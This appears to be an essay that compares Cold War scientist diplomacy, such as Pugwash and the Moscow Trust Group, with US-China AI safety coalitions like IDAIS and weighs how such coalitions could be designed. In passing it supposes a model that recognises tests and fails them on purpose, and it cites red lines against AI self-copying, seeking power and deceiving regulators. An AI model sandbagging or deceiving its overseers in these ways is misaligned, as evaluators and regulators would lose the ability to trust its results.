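The Pugwash conferences began in 1957 in the Canadian village of that name. Scientists from both sides attended as individuals and discussed arms control in private, without reporters, much as Chinese and Western scientists now discuss AI at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Soviet scientists needed official permission to attend, so Western participants met only people the Soviet state trusted. But those people could present ideas from the conferences to their leaders as technical advice, which the leaders could adopt without seeming to give in to foreign pressure.

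One such idea concerned underground nuclear tests, which can look like small earthquakes on distant instruments. American officials therefore wanted to send inspectors to Soviet territory, but Soviet officials regarded inspectors as spies. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that would need few visits. That December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three of the detectors. The two governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and their 1963 treaty did not need the detectors because it banned tests everywhere except underground.

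Agreement on missile defence took longer. Many Soviet officials thought it obviously made people safer, but American scientists argued at Pugwash meetings that it could make them less safe. Suppose each country has 100 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 80 of the other side's. The 20 that survive are enough to deter the attack. If the attacker also has a defence that can stop 20 missiles, it may hope to escape retaliation, and its frightened rival will build more missiles. In 1967 the Soviet premier still publicly supported missile defences, but in 1972 the Soviet Union and the United States signed a treaty that strictly limited them.

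The political scientist Matthew Evangelista follows both debates inside the Soviet government. *Unarmed Forces*, a Physics Today review of his 1999 book, calls his case for the scientists' influence "powerful". Some Soviet insiders made the same case at the time. In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, drafted a report for the Academy of Sciences that credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the test ban and the missile defence treaty. He had reason to exaggerate his group's success because the Academy oversaw it.

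Many observers consider the activists' influence negligible and give Ronald Reagan's administration sole credit for ending the Cold War, according to the publisher's summary of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*. Even if they are right about the 1980s, the activists may still have influenced the treaties of 1963 and 1972. A more serious objection is that Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments a few weeks after the London conference, and missile defences were expensive and unreliable. Evangelista has since written, in an ISSF forum for historians of international security, that newer research gives a much fuller account of the Soviet side than he could. The scientists probably helped Soviet leaders understand the case for these treaties, but nobody has shown that the leaders would have refused to sign without that help.

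Sakharov's experience shows how much the private route mattered. He also opposed missile defences, and in 1967 officials refused his request to say so in a Soviet newspaper. The next year he made the argument in an essay that also called for intellectual freedom. Readers copied the essay by hand, and foreign newspapers printed it. The authorities removed him from secret weapons work.

### The Moscow Trust Group

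On 4 June 1982, eleven people invited foreign reporters to a Moscow flat and announced the Group to Establish Trust Between the USSR and the USA, usually called the Moscow Trust Group. In their founding appeal, included in the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Documents of the Soviet Groups to Establish Trust* (1984), they accused neither government of wanting war and proposed that ordinary citizens of both countries join the politicians in disarmament talks. The group also collected suggestions from the public. One was to exchange schoolchildren, including leaders' children, as a guarantee against a surprise attack. Another was to make foreign telephone calls cheaper, since one minute cost an average Soviet worker seven hours' pay.

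The members were as careful about how they presented themselves as the environmental groups in Guangdong. They said they agreed with Soviet policy on nuclear disarmament and were not dissidents. Sergei Batovrin, the young artist who spoke for them, said they wanted to work alongside the authorities.

Police began confining members to their homes within about a week. In July two professors received 15 days' detention for "hooliganism". In August, the day after Batovrin exhibited 88 anti-war paintings in his flat, the authorities put him in a psychiatric hospital for about a month. Yuri Zhukov, the head of the official Soviet Peace Committee, cabled Western campaigners that nobody in the Soviet peace movement had ever been arrested and that the two professors had beaten a woman on a bus.

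The penalties then grew harsher. In October 1983 a court sentenced Oleg Radzinsky, one of the group's founders, to a year in prison and five years of exile. According to the group, the evidence was a short story and a play that he had shown to friends. The following August, a member told The Christian Science Monitor about the arrest of 50 members (*50 members of peace group arrested in Soviet Union*).

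Some Western campaigners doubted the group's motives because about half of the founders had applied to emigrate and been refused. The pamphlet *Moscow Independent Peace Group* (Stead and Grunberg, 1982) reports that a British geographer spent two long evenings in June 1982 with Yuri Medvedkov, one of the detained professors, without hearing any mention of peace. But according to a fellow member, Batovrin turned down permission to emigrate while in hospital so that he could continue the group's work.

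The Trust Group members' motives do not explain their punishment, since IPPNW's Soviet doctors also wanted disarmament and friendship with Americans. The group differed from the doctors mainly in its independence. It had gathered at least 300 signatures, planned a demonstration near the foreign ministry and written directly to foreigners. Thirty years later, King and colleagues found that Chinese censors were similarly wary of independent organising.

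Foreigners who wanted to meet the group had to consider their official hosts. In July 1982 about 250 Scandinavian peace marchers, most of them women, passed through Moscow with the Soviet Peace Committee's help. Under pressure and short of time, they decided not to meet the group. Only one marcher, Danielle Grunberg, went with two journalists to see its members. Some of the march's leaders thought that Soviet attitudes changed that day. Guards appeared on trains and station platforms, and officials held up women arriving to join the march, searching their luggage for three hours.

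### Havel's reply to Western campaigners

European Nuclear Disarmament (END), a campaign against nuclear weapons in Eastern and Western Europe, took up the Trust Group's cause. It wrote to Brezhnev that questions of war and peace were too important to leave to governments, and that Soviet citizens therefore needed freedom of speech and assembly. Other Western campaigners thought that raising human rights would only make disarmament harder.

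The Czech playwright Václav Havel, who had spent four years in prison for his activism, addressed this disagreement in April 1985 in *An Anatomy of Reticence* (Havel, 1986). He first explained why dissidents in Eastern Europe were slow to sign Western peace petitions. In Czechoslovakia, people had to carry banners with the word "peace" at official parades, where it meant agreeing with Soviet policy. A West German risked very little by signing a petition against missiles, but questioning defence policy in Prague could mark someone as a dissident for life. *Václav Havel and the Czechoslovak Dissident Communist Regime's Thoughts* (Szaniszló, 2024) retells Havel's story of two Italian women who brought a women's peace manifesto to Prague. Only about five of the dissidents they approached signed it.

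Havel then argued that weapons were a result of political conflict and not its cause. He reasoned that a government that silences its citizens can arm itself as it likes, and that one that lies to them will also lie to other states, so "internal arbitrary rule will be reflected in arbitrary external relations". He concluded that disarmament talks could at best improve the atmosphere and that lasting peace depended on respect for human rights, which reverses Lown's order.

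He admired the Western campaigners' concern for the world. *A Czech View of the Western Peace Movement* (Wade, 1986) highlights two serious complaints he had about them. The campaigners had failed to treat peace and human rights as inseparable, and they had hardly protested against the Soviet war in Afghanistan, the only war a European state was then fighting.

The treaties on Millionshchikov's list offer a partial test of Havel's argument. The Soviet Union remained a dictatorship, but after 1963 it stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, where other countries could detect the tests. It also signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, another treaty on the list, which had no inspections. It then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which Russia's president admitted only in 1992. Soviet scientists who knew about the programme had no free press to tell.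 Havel was therefore too pessimistic about agreements that foreigners can check, but he was right to distrust those that depend on a government's honesty.

### Who gained and who paid

In August 1983, ten members of the Trust Group with academic degrees wrote to Chazov and to Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who headed another official peace committee. They offered to join meetings with Western campaigners. Chazov's committee replied that it had no international conferences planned in Moscow that autumn. Velikhov did not answer, and the group said its members at the Academy of Sciences were immediately ordered out of Moscow on pointless business trips. The Soviet scientists who gave Westerners access to the state also helped, willingly or not, to keep independent campaigners away from those Westerners.

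| Group | What it achieved | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|
| IPPNW | Public warnings in both countries and meetings with Soviet leaders | Sakharov and other critics, who lost a possible defender |
| Pugwash | Technical ideas that reached Soviet leaders and probably helped with treaties | Soviet scientists without official approval, who had no part in it |
| Moscow Trust Group | Foreign attention, but no known effect on Soviet weapons | Its own members |

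Western members of the approved groups may have had more freedom to speak up than they used. Soviet leaders badly wanted the Western peace movement to stop the new American missiles in Europe, so they had reason to tolerate some criticism from it. END thought that foreign protests might have helped to free Batovrin. In November 1983 several Canadians, including Spencer (*Soviet activist threatened*, 1984), visited the Trust Group twice, for eight hours in all, while they were guests of the Soviet Peace Committee.

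The danger of such contacts fell mostly on the Soviet side, since visiting campaigners could go home. Olga Medvedkova, a geographer and Medvedkov's wife, went to the official committee's offices with campaigners from England. In December 1983 prosecutors accused her of beating a policeman outside Radzinsky's trial, but her colleagues believed the visit was one of the real reasons for the charge. She faced three years in a labour camp, but after protests abroad a court gave her a suspended sentence.

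## What global AI safety coalitions gain and lose

Like the Soviet scientists at Pugwash, most Chinese scientists who discuss AI safety with foreigners have their government's trust. They can take a warning to officials no foreign campaigner could reach. But they can't safely speak for everyone in China whom AI may harm, so a coalition that includes them has to decide who will speak for the rest.

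### Who speaks for China

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the search company Baidu, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023 with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the statements from the first four meetings. Yao signed all four, and Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi signed three each. The chief executive of the AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, signed in Beijing in 2024.

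After the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. The organisers say the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". The lists include no Chinese labour organiser, independent journalist or campaigner against surveillance. The fifth meeting took place in London in April 2026, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

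Yao and Zhang are also senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Bengio whose second edition came out in 2026. Bengio also co-chairs a new United Nations scientific panel on AI with the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. The panel has 40 members, at most two from any country. Its first report, in July 2026, covered human rights and democracy as well as security. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, explain that Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

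Ten founding members, not including China, launched a network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024. The China AI Safety and Development Association therefore deals with foreign institutes from outside the network. Singer and colleagues found its leaders' claims of government support credible but the exact relationship unclear. A foreign institute may not know whether a view it hears from the association is the state's or an individual professor's.

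The Chinese government represents itself at the international AI summits. It sent a vice minister of science and technology to Bletchley in 2023. The hosts replaced "safety" in the summit's title with "action" for Paris in 2025 and "impact" for Delhi in 2026. China signed the closing statement in Paris, while the United States and Britain refused.

All 193 UN member states had seats at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, alongside companies, researchers and civil society groups. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The UN will hold a second session in New York in May 2027 but has not yet authorised a third.

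China has also founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, with foreign minister Wang Yi signing for China, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) places it outside the UN system and names Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia among the founders. Vietnam and Iran signed two weeks later, Fudan University (2026) reports. The members include democracies as well as authoritarian states. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) described its leadership and governance as unfinished, so it is too early to know whether independent groups will have any part in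 it.

Only governments take part in the official talks between the United States and China. President Trump's visit to China in May 2026 produced an agreement to cooperate on AI "guardrails", as Wang recounts. After a second summit in September, Washington announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement mentioned this.

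### Five texts compared

Two of the texts in the table below come from the Dialogues. One is IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting. The other is the London statement, which Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published in Chinese and English in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Governments adopted the Bletchley Declaration and UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021). Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025 and still run it. More than 300 prominent people have signed it.

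| Text | Loss of control | Weapons and attacks | Surveillance and human rights | Who endorsed it from China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, 2021 | Humans keep ultimate responsibility | Life-and-death decisions should not pass to AI | No social scoring or mass surveillance; human rights throughout | The government |
| Bletchley, 2023 | Risk from "unintended issues of control" | Concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Human rights need protection; no mention of surveillance | The government |
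| Dialogues, Beijing, 2024 | No AI should copy itself without approval, seek undue power or deceive regulators | No serious help with weapons of mass destruction; no damaging autonomous cyberattacks | No mention of either | Yao, Zhang, Xue, Fu, Zeng and others |
| Global Call, 2025 | Human control will become harder to exert | Engineered pandemics and threats to security | "Systematic human rights violations"; surveillance only in the organisers' notes | Yao, Zhang, Xue, Zeng, two Beijing institutes and Zhipu |
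| Dialogues, London, 2026 | A future danger, in the closing paragraph | The main subject: attacks by non-state actors | User privacy, but no mention of state surveillance or human rights | Yao, Zhang and others |

The Chinese government has accepted a UNESCO text with stronger language on surveillance than the Dialogues have ever used. Chinese scientists could have quoted that text in either statement and noted that their government had accepted it. They may have left it out from caution, or because they had met to discuss catastrophes and a passage on police cameras would have seemed out of place in a statement about engineered viruses.

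Although the Beijing statement does not mention rights, its signatories made a bold proposal on accountability. They proposed that a country's access to global markets should depend on whether an international audit found that its AI regulations met a global standard. Foreign auditors would therefore judge the work of the Chinese state. The signatories included a former Chinese vice foreign minister and an adviser to China's cabinet. This shows that prominent Chinese experts can endorse a text that calls for the state to be accountable to outsiders, at least when the subject is runaway AI and nobody has yet been accused of anything.

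In the Global Call, Chinese scientists signed a warning about human rights violations that did not say who might commit them. The organisers give a ban on AI for mass surveillance as one example of a possible red line, but add that the campaign endorses no specific list and that their notes may not reflect every signatory's views. They then held six workshops in five countries. Six dangers came up every time:

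- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- harm to children

Mass surveillance was not among them. The organisers name officials from the European Union, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark as participants, but none from China, so pressure from Beijing is a poor explanation for the omission. Democratic governments also run surveillance systems, and people looking for points everyone agrees on tend to leave out things some of their own governments do.

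### UNESCO's words against mass surveillance

The UNESCO recommendation shows that a text can criticise state surveillance and still get China's support. It states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes" and calls for protection of whistle-blowers. Under the recommendation, people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and ask a named official or employee to review and correct it. Lao Dongyan had wanted much the same for Beijing subway passengers two years earlier.

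VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* saw China's support for UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics as important at the time. But the recommendation demanded little of member states, which would apply it "on a voluntary basis" and in line with their own constitutional practice and governing structures. It doesn't define mass surveillance, so a government can claim that its cameras are ordinary policing. It also names no offenders. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that the members included countries known to use AI for this kind of surveillance, and that UNESCO officials admitted to "difficult conversations" beforehand.

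There is no sign that the recommendation restrained the Chinese police. In the four years after its adoption, China introduced the national internet identity and wrote facial recognition rules that restrict shops more than police. Chinese surveillance might have grown even faster without the recommendation, but nobody has offered evidence of that.

UNESCO has done most of its follow-up work elsewhere. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) quotes UNESCO as saying it has helped nearly 60 countries, largely in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, assess their readiness and write plans. These countries may benefit from the text in ways that China has not.

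A Chinese lawyer could still quote the recommendation to a police bureau, much as environmental groups quote central rules to city governments, but nothing suggests that Beijing wants the police to obey it. The organisers of the Global Call treat the recommendation as an existing red line that all of UNESCO's members have adopted. The members did adopt that wording, but the claim gives a misleading picture of what governments do.

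### A narrower agenda

One objection to coalitions with members in authoritarian states has four steps:

1. Members in those states can safely endorse only some demands.
2. The coalition publishes only what all its members endorse.
3. Its statements therefore leave out demands such as limits on police surveillance.
4. Governments, funders and researchers come to treat those statements as a list of what matters in AI safety.

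The experiences of Lao and others support the claim that some demands are dangerous for Chinese members, and a consensus statement by definition contains only what everyone accepts. It is harder to show that surveillance would have been included if no Chinese scientist had taken part, given what happened at the Global Call's workshops. The last step is the least certain, because a funder who reads the London statement may also read the UN panel's chapter on human rights.

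Defenders of the Dialogues can reply that specialised groups are normal. Nobody expects a conference on aircraft safety to discuss airport strip searches. That reply works as long as the coalition describes itself accurately. Calling a statement one on "AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse" makes its scope clear, but the group would mislead people if it presented its list as the world's view of AI safety.

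A narrow agenda can also affect surveillance without mentioning it. The London signatories recommend that developers verify the identity of anyone using the models most capable of cyberattack and monitor those users for misuse, with "appropriate safeguards for user privacy". Users might be able to enforce such safeguards in a country with independent courts. In China, developers could conveniently check identities through the national internet identity, which the police ministry runs. The recommendation is reasonable as a defence against hackers, but a coalition that included someone like Lao would probably have asked who else would see the records.

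### False consensus

Partners can sign the same statement and mean different things by it. This does harm when one of them relies on the agreement, for instance by accepting the other's test results or giving up its own safeguards.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". The China Media Project replied that in Chinese standards the word for safety also covers political control. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July 2026 speech similarly writes that "controllability" can refer to political control or to cybersecurity. A foreign negotiator can therefore infer less from Xi's words about human control than it seems.

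Translation causes trouble even in carefully drafted texts. In the English version of the London statement, a footnote defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and others "with intent and capacity to misuse AI capabilities". The official Chinese version defines them as actors without government authorisation (未经政府授权的行为者), whose motives may include ideology or money. Read literally, the Chinese definition would cover an independent human rights group. The rest of the text is plainly about attackers, so the translators probably didn't intend this, but a Chinese official could still quote the footnote against such a group. The versions also give different figures for what is at stake, with trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English, and hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese.

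Supporters of cooperation can answer that agreements often start vague and that people find out what they disagree about by working on the details. Some of the Beijing red lines are already fairly precise. For example, researchers can test whether a model copies itself to another computer without permission, but they would find it much harder to agree on when an AI system has "unduly" increased its power.

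Dong, at Tsinghua, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere can settle which capabilities to test, what evidence a developer should produce before release, and how outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets. Dong concedes that verification cannot remove politics, because people still have to choose the red lines and the sources of test data.

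In July 2026 the Chinese state research academy CAICT launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their tests and benchmarks for AI models, Tanner and colleagues report. Since Chinese testers check political answers as well as dangerous abilities, a foreign institute that joined would need to see every question in the shared collection, or it might help certify a model as safe partly because the model refuses to discuss Tiananmen.

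### Legitimacy for a repressive government

A government that imprisons lawyers may gain respectability from hosting Nobel laureates. This counts against a coalition only if the government values the prestige, the prestige makes repression easier, and the coalition adds to that prestige by keeping quiet.

The Chinese government seems to value the prestige. Singer and colleagues think it backed its AI safety association mainly to gain a role in global AI governance. The effect on repression is much harder to establish, and no arrest or act of censorship has an obvious link to an AI safety meeting. China also has greater sources of prestige. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing ceremony in Shanghai for the World AI Cooperation Organization, and the ceremony would have gone ahead despite a boycott by thirty computer scientists.

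Wang, writing in June 2026, contrasts the two sides of the official talks. American negotiators arrive under pressure from courts, companies, reporters and campaigners who disagree with one another, while Chinese negotiators bring a single state position, with no independent organisations at home to raise other concerns. Wang warns that anyone who treats Beijing's priorities as all of China's "risks reinforcing the very system that suppresses those voices".

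Her evidence that some concerns are missing is good, but she gives no example of talks that reinforced the system. A negotiator who misunderstood Chinese opinion might do no harm if the agreement was about, say, keeping AI out of nuclear command. Harm is more likely when negotiators decide which dangers deserve joint tests, money and a place on the agenda, because none of them would notice the dangers left out.

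It is unclear who could supply the missing views. Exiled lawyers and human rights groups can describe abuses that people inside China cannot, but they left for particular reasons and may not share the worries of a delivery rider in Chengdu. Opinion surveys reach more people, but censorship and fear distort the answers. A negotiator can still consult both and avoid saying "China wants" when the evidence only shows what the government wants.

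The case for dealing with the Chinese government, however it came to power, is strong where the danger is catastrophic. An engineered virus or a runaway AI system would spread across borders. The UN panel estimates that China has about 15 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with about 75 per cent for the United States, so Chinese developers could plausibly build a dangerous system. Only the Chinese government can compel them to test it or stop, and foreigners who want that to happen need its agreement.

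Wang accepts much of this. She calls some cooperation "not only desirable but necessary", and her objection is to people who mistake the government's position for public consent. The argument for talking to Beijing also doesn't imply that everyone involved should stay silent about repression, unless Beijing makes silence a condition and the talks are worth accepting it. The scientists who signed in Beijing and Shanghai have not said that anybody set such a condition, but none may have been needed if they all guessed what their hosts would dislike.

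### Danger to local partners

Foreign members of a coalition can criticise the Chinese police and then leave the country. The danger to their Chinese colleagues depends on whether officials know about the connection, blame the colleagues for the criticism, and have any reason not to punish them.

Officials probably know about these foreign contacts, because registered Chinese NGOs must report them. They have a reason not to act against somebody like Yao, whose prize and reputation they find useful. He and Zhang have kept signing statements since 2023 without visible damage to their standing, and Tsinghua publicises their part in the Dialogues on its websites. A prominent scientist who signs an approved text on loss of control is therefore probably quite safe.

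That record is weak evidence about the risks to people with less protection. Suppose a foreign member of a coalition publishes a report on police cameras in Xinjiang a week after a joint workshop in Beijing. The police may want to know who at the workshop supplied the information. Yao could probably ignore the question, but a junior researcher who had only interpreted for the visitors might struggle to prove she knew nothing about the report. A coalition can lower the risk by letting members withdraw without giving a reason and by asking each one which activities may use their name. Some risk would remain, because the police don't need good evidence to question someone.

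### Three ways to build a coalition

A coalition can respond to these problems by keeping to technical matters, requiring members to respect human rights, or leaving some subjects to outside groups.

| Design | What it can verify | Whom it exposes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical coalition | How a model behaves in tests that several members can repeat | Scientists whose results embarrass a company or ministry at home | A developer withholds its model, or the danger lies in how a government uses AI |
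| Human rights as a condition | Laws, contracts and published disclosures; police practice only with access | Members in authoritarian states, who must refuse or sign something dangerous | The states that matter most stay out, or democratic members break the rules |
| Division of labour | Models in joint tests, and abuses that outsiders can document from abroad | Witnesses, and anyone suspected of helping the outside groups | Officials stop treating the groups as separate, or nobody listens to the outsiders |

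Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a good example of the work of a narrow, technical coalition. Contributors from Fudan University and the technology company Huawei helped produce its list of research priorities, which includes assessing the risk of losing control of AI and building secure testing facilities.

Such a coalition could do more if its members tested models jointly. Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai and one in London each run the same 100 hacking tasks on one model. The London team reports that the model completed 40, and the Shanghai team reports 15. They can exchange records of each attempt to find out whether one team gave the model better tools or scored it more generously. The records let each team check the other's result without access to the model's inner workings.

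The method works only for models that both laboratories can use. It would miss a secret military system, or a model that recognised the tests and failed on purpose in both cities. It also wouldn't help someone whom a police algorithm had misidentified, because no member of the coalition would be examining the police.

Three researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argue in the Open Forum article *'AI safety' also means protection from authoritarian abuse* that democracies should make human rights central to AI safety. They want a global ban on undisclosed political censorship in AI models, limits on the export of surveillance technology, and legal protection for the researchers, journalists and auditors who test AI systems. They also want governments to stop buying opaque or politically filtered models.

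Much of this can go ahead without China's consent. A democratic government can refuse to buy a chatbot with undisclosed political filters, and testers can look for the filters by asking it questions. But an international coalition that required members to accept the whole list would lose its Chinese scientists, because professors at state universities cannot endorse a ban on their own government's censorship and expect to keep their jobs.

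The Global Fund won concessions for Chinese HIV groups by attaching a condition to money that health officials wanted. An AI safety coalition has mostly prestige and technical advice to offer. Governments that together controlled access to chips or markets would have more leverage, but they would be asking Beijing to give up tools the government considers vital to its survival. Chinese officials would also conclude, with some reason, that the safety talks were about changing their political system.

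Democracies might not meet the condition either. The Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding treaty on AI and human rights, opened for signature in September 2024 and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance from a US$200 million contract with the American defence department, according to the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. That June, President Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. If the United States would not accept a rule against mass surveillance itself, the Chinese government would see the rule as another American attempt to gain an advantage over China.

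Under this division of labour, Chinese and foreign scientists work together on the technical questions while separate organisations investigate surveillance and censorship. The technical group does not ask its Chinese members to approve, read or know about the other work. The two sides need separate staff, funding and confidential files. If one foundation openly paid for both, officials would have an easy reason to treat them as one campaign.

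The two sides can still help each other through what they publish. If the technical group releases its testing software, a human rights organisation can use it to measure a chatbot's political refusals without contacting anyone in China. The technical group can also open its documents with a disclaimer such as "This statement does not assess how governments use AI". A Chinese member can sign this because it applies to every country, and readers will not mistake the group's silence for approval.

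Bengio's work suggests that the arrangement is possible. He signs narrow statements with Chinese scientists while co-chairing a UN panel whose report covers human rights and democracy. The Chinese founders of the Dialogues still signed with him in London. But he is a famous Canadian, and the panel accuses no particular government. Chinese officials might react differently if he published an investigation of the Beijing police.

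The division of labour is easier for Chinese members to accept than a human rights condition would be, and it leaves fewer subjects unmentioned than a purely technical coalition does. Its weakness is that scientists who discuss loss of control get meetings with ministers, while people who document police surveillance mostly publish reports that those ministers can ignore. Foreign governments could correct some of this imbalance by hearing evidence from the outside groups before they negotiate, and by raising individual cases themselves, since a diplomat can ask about a detained researcher at far less risk than the researcher's colleagues can.
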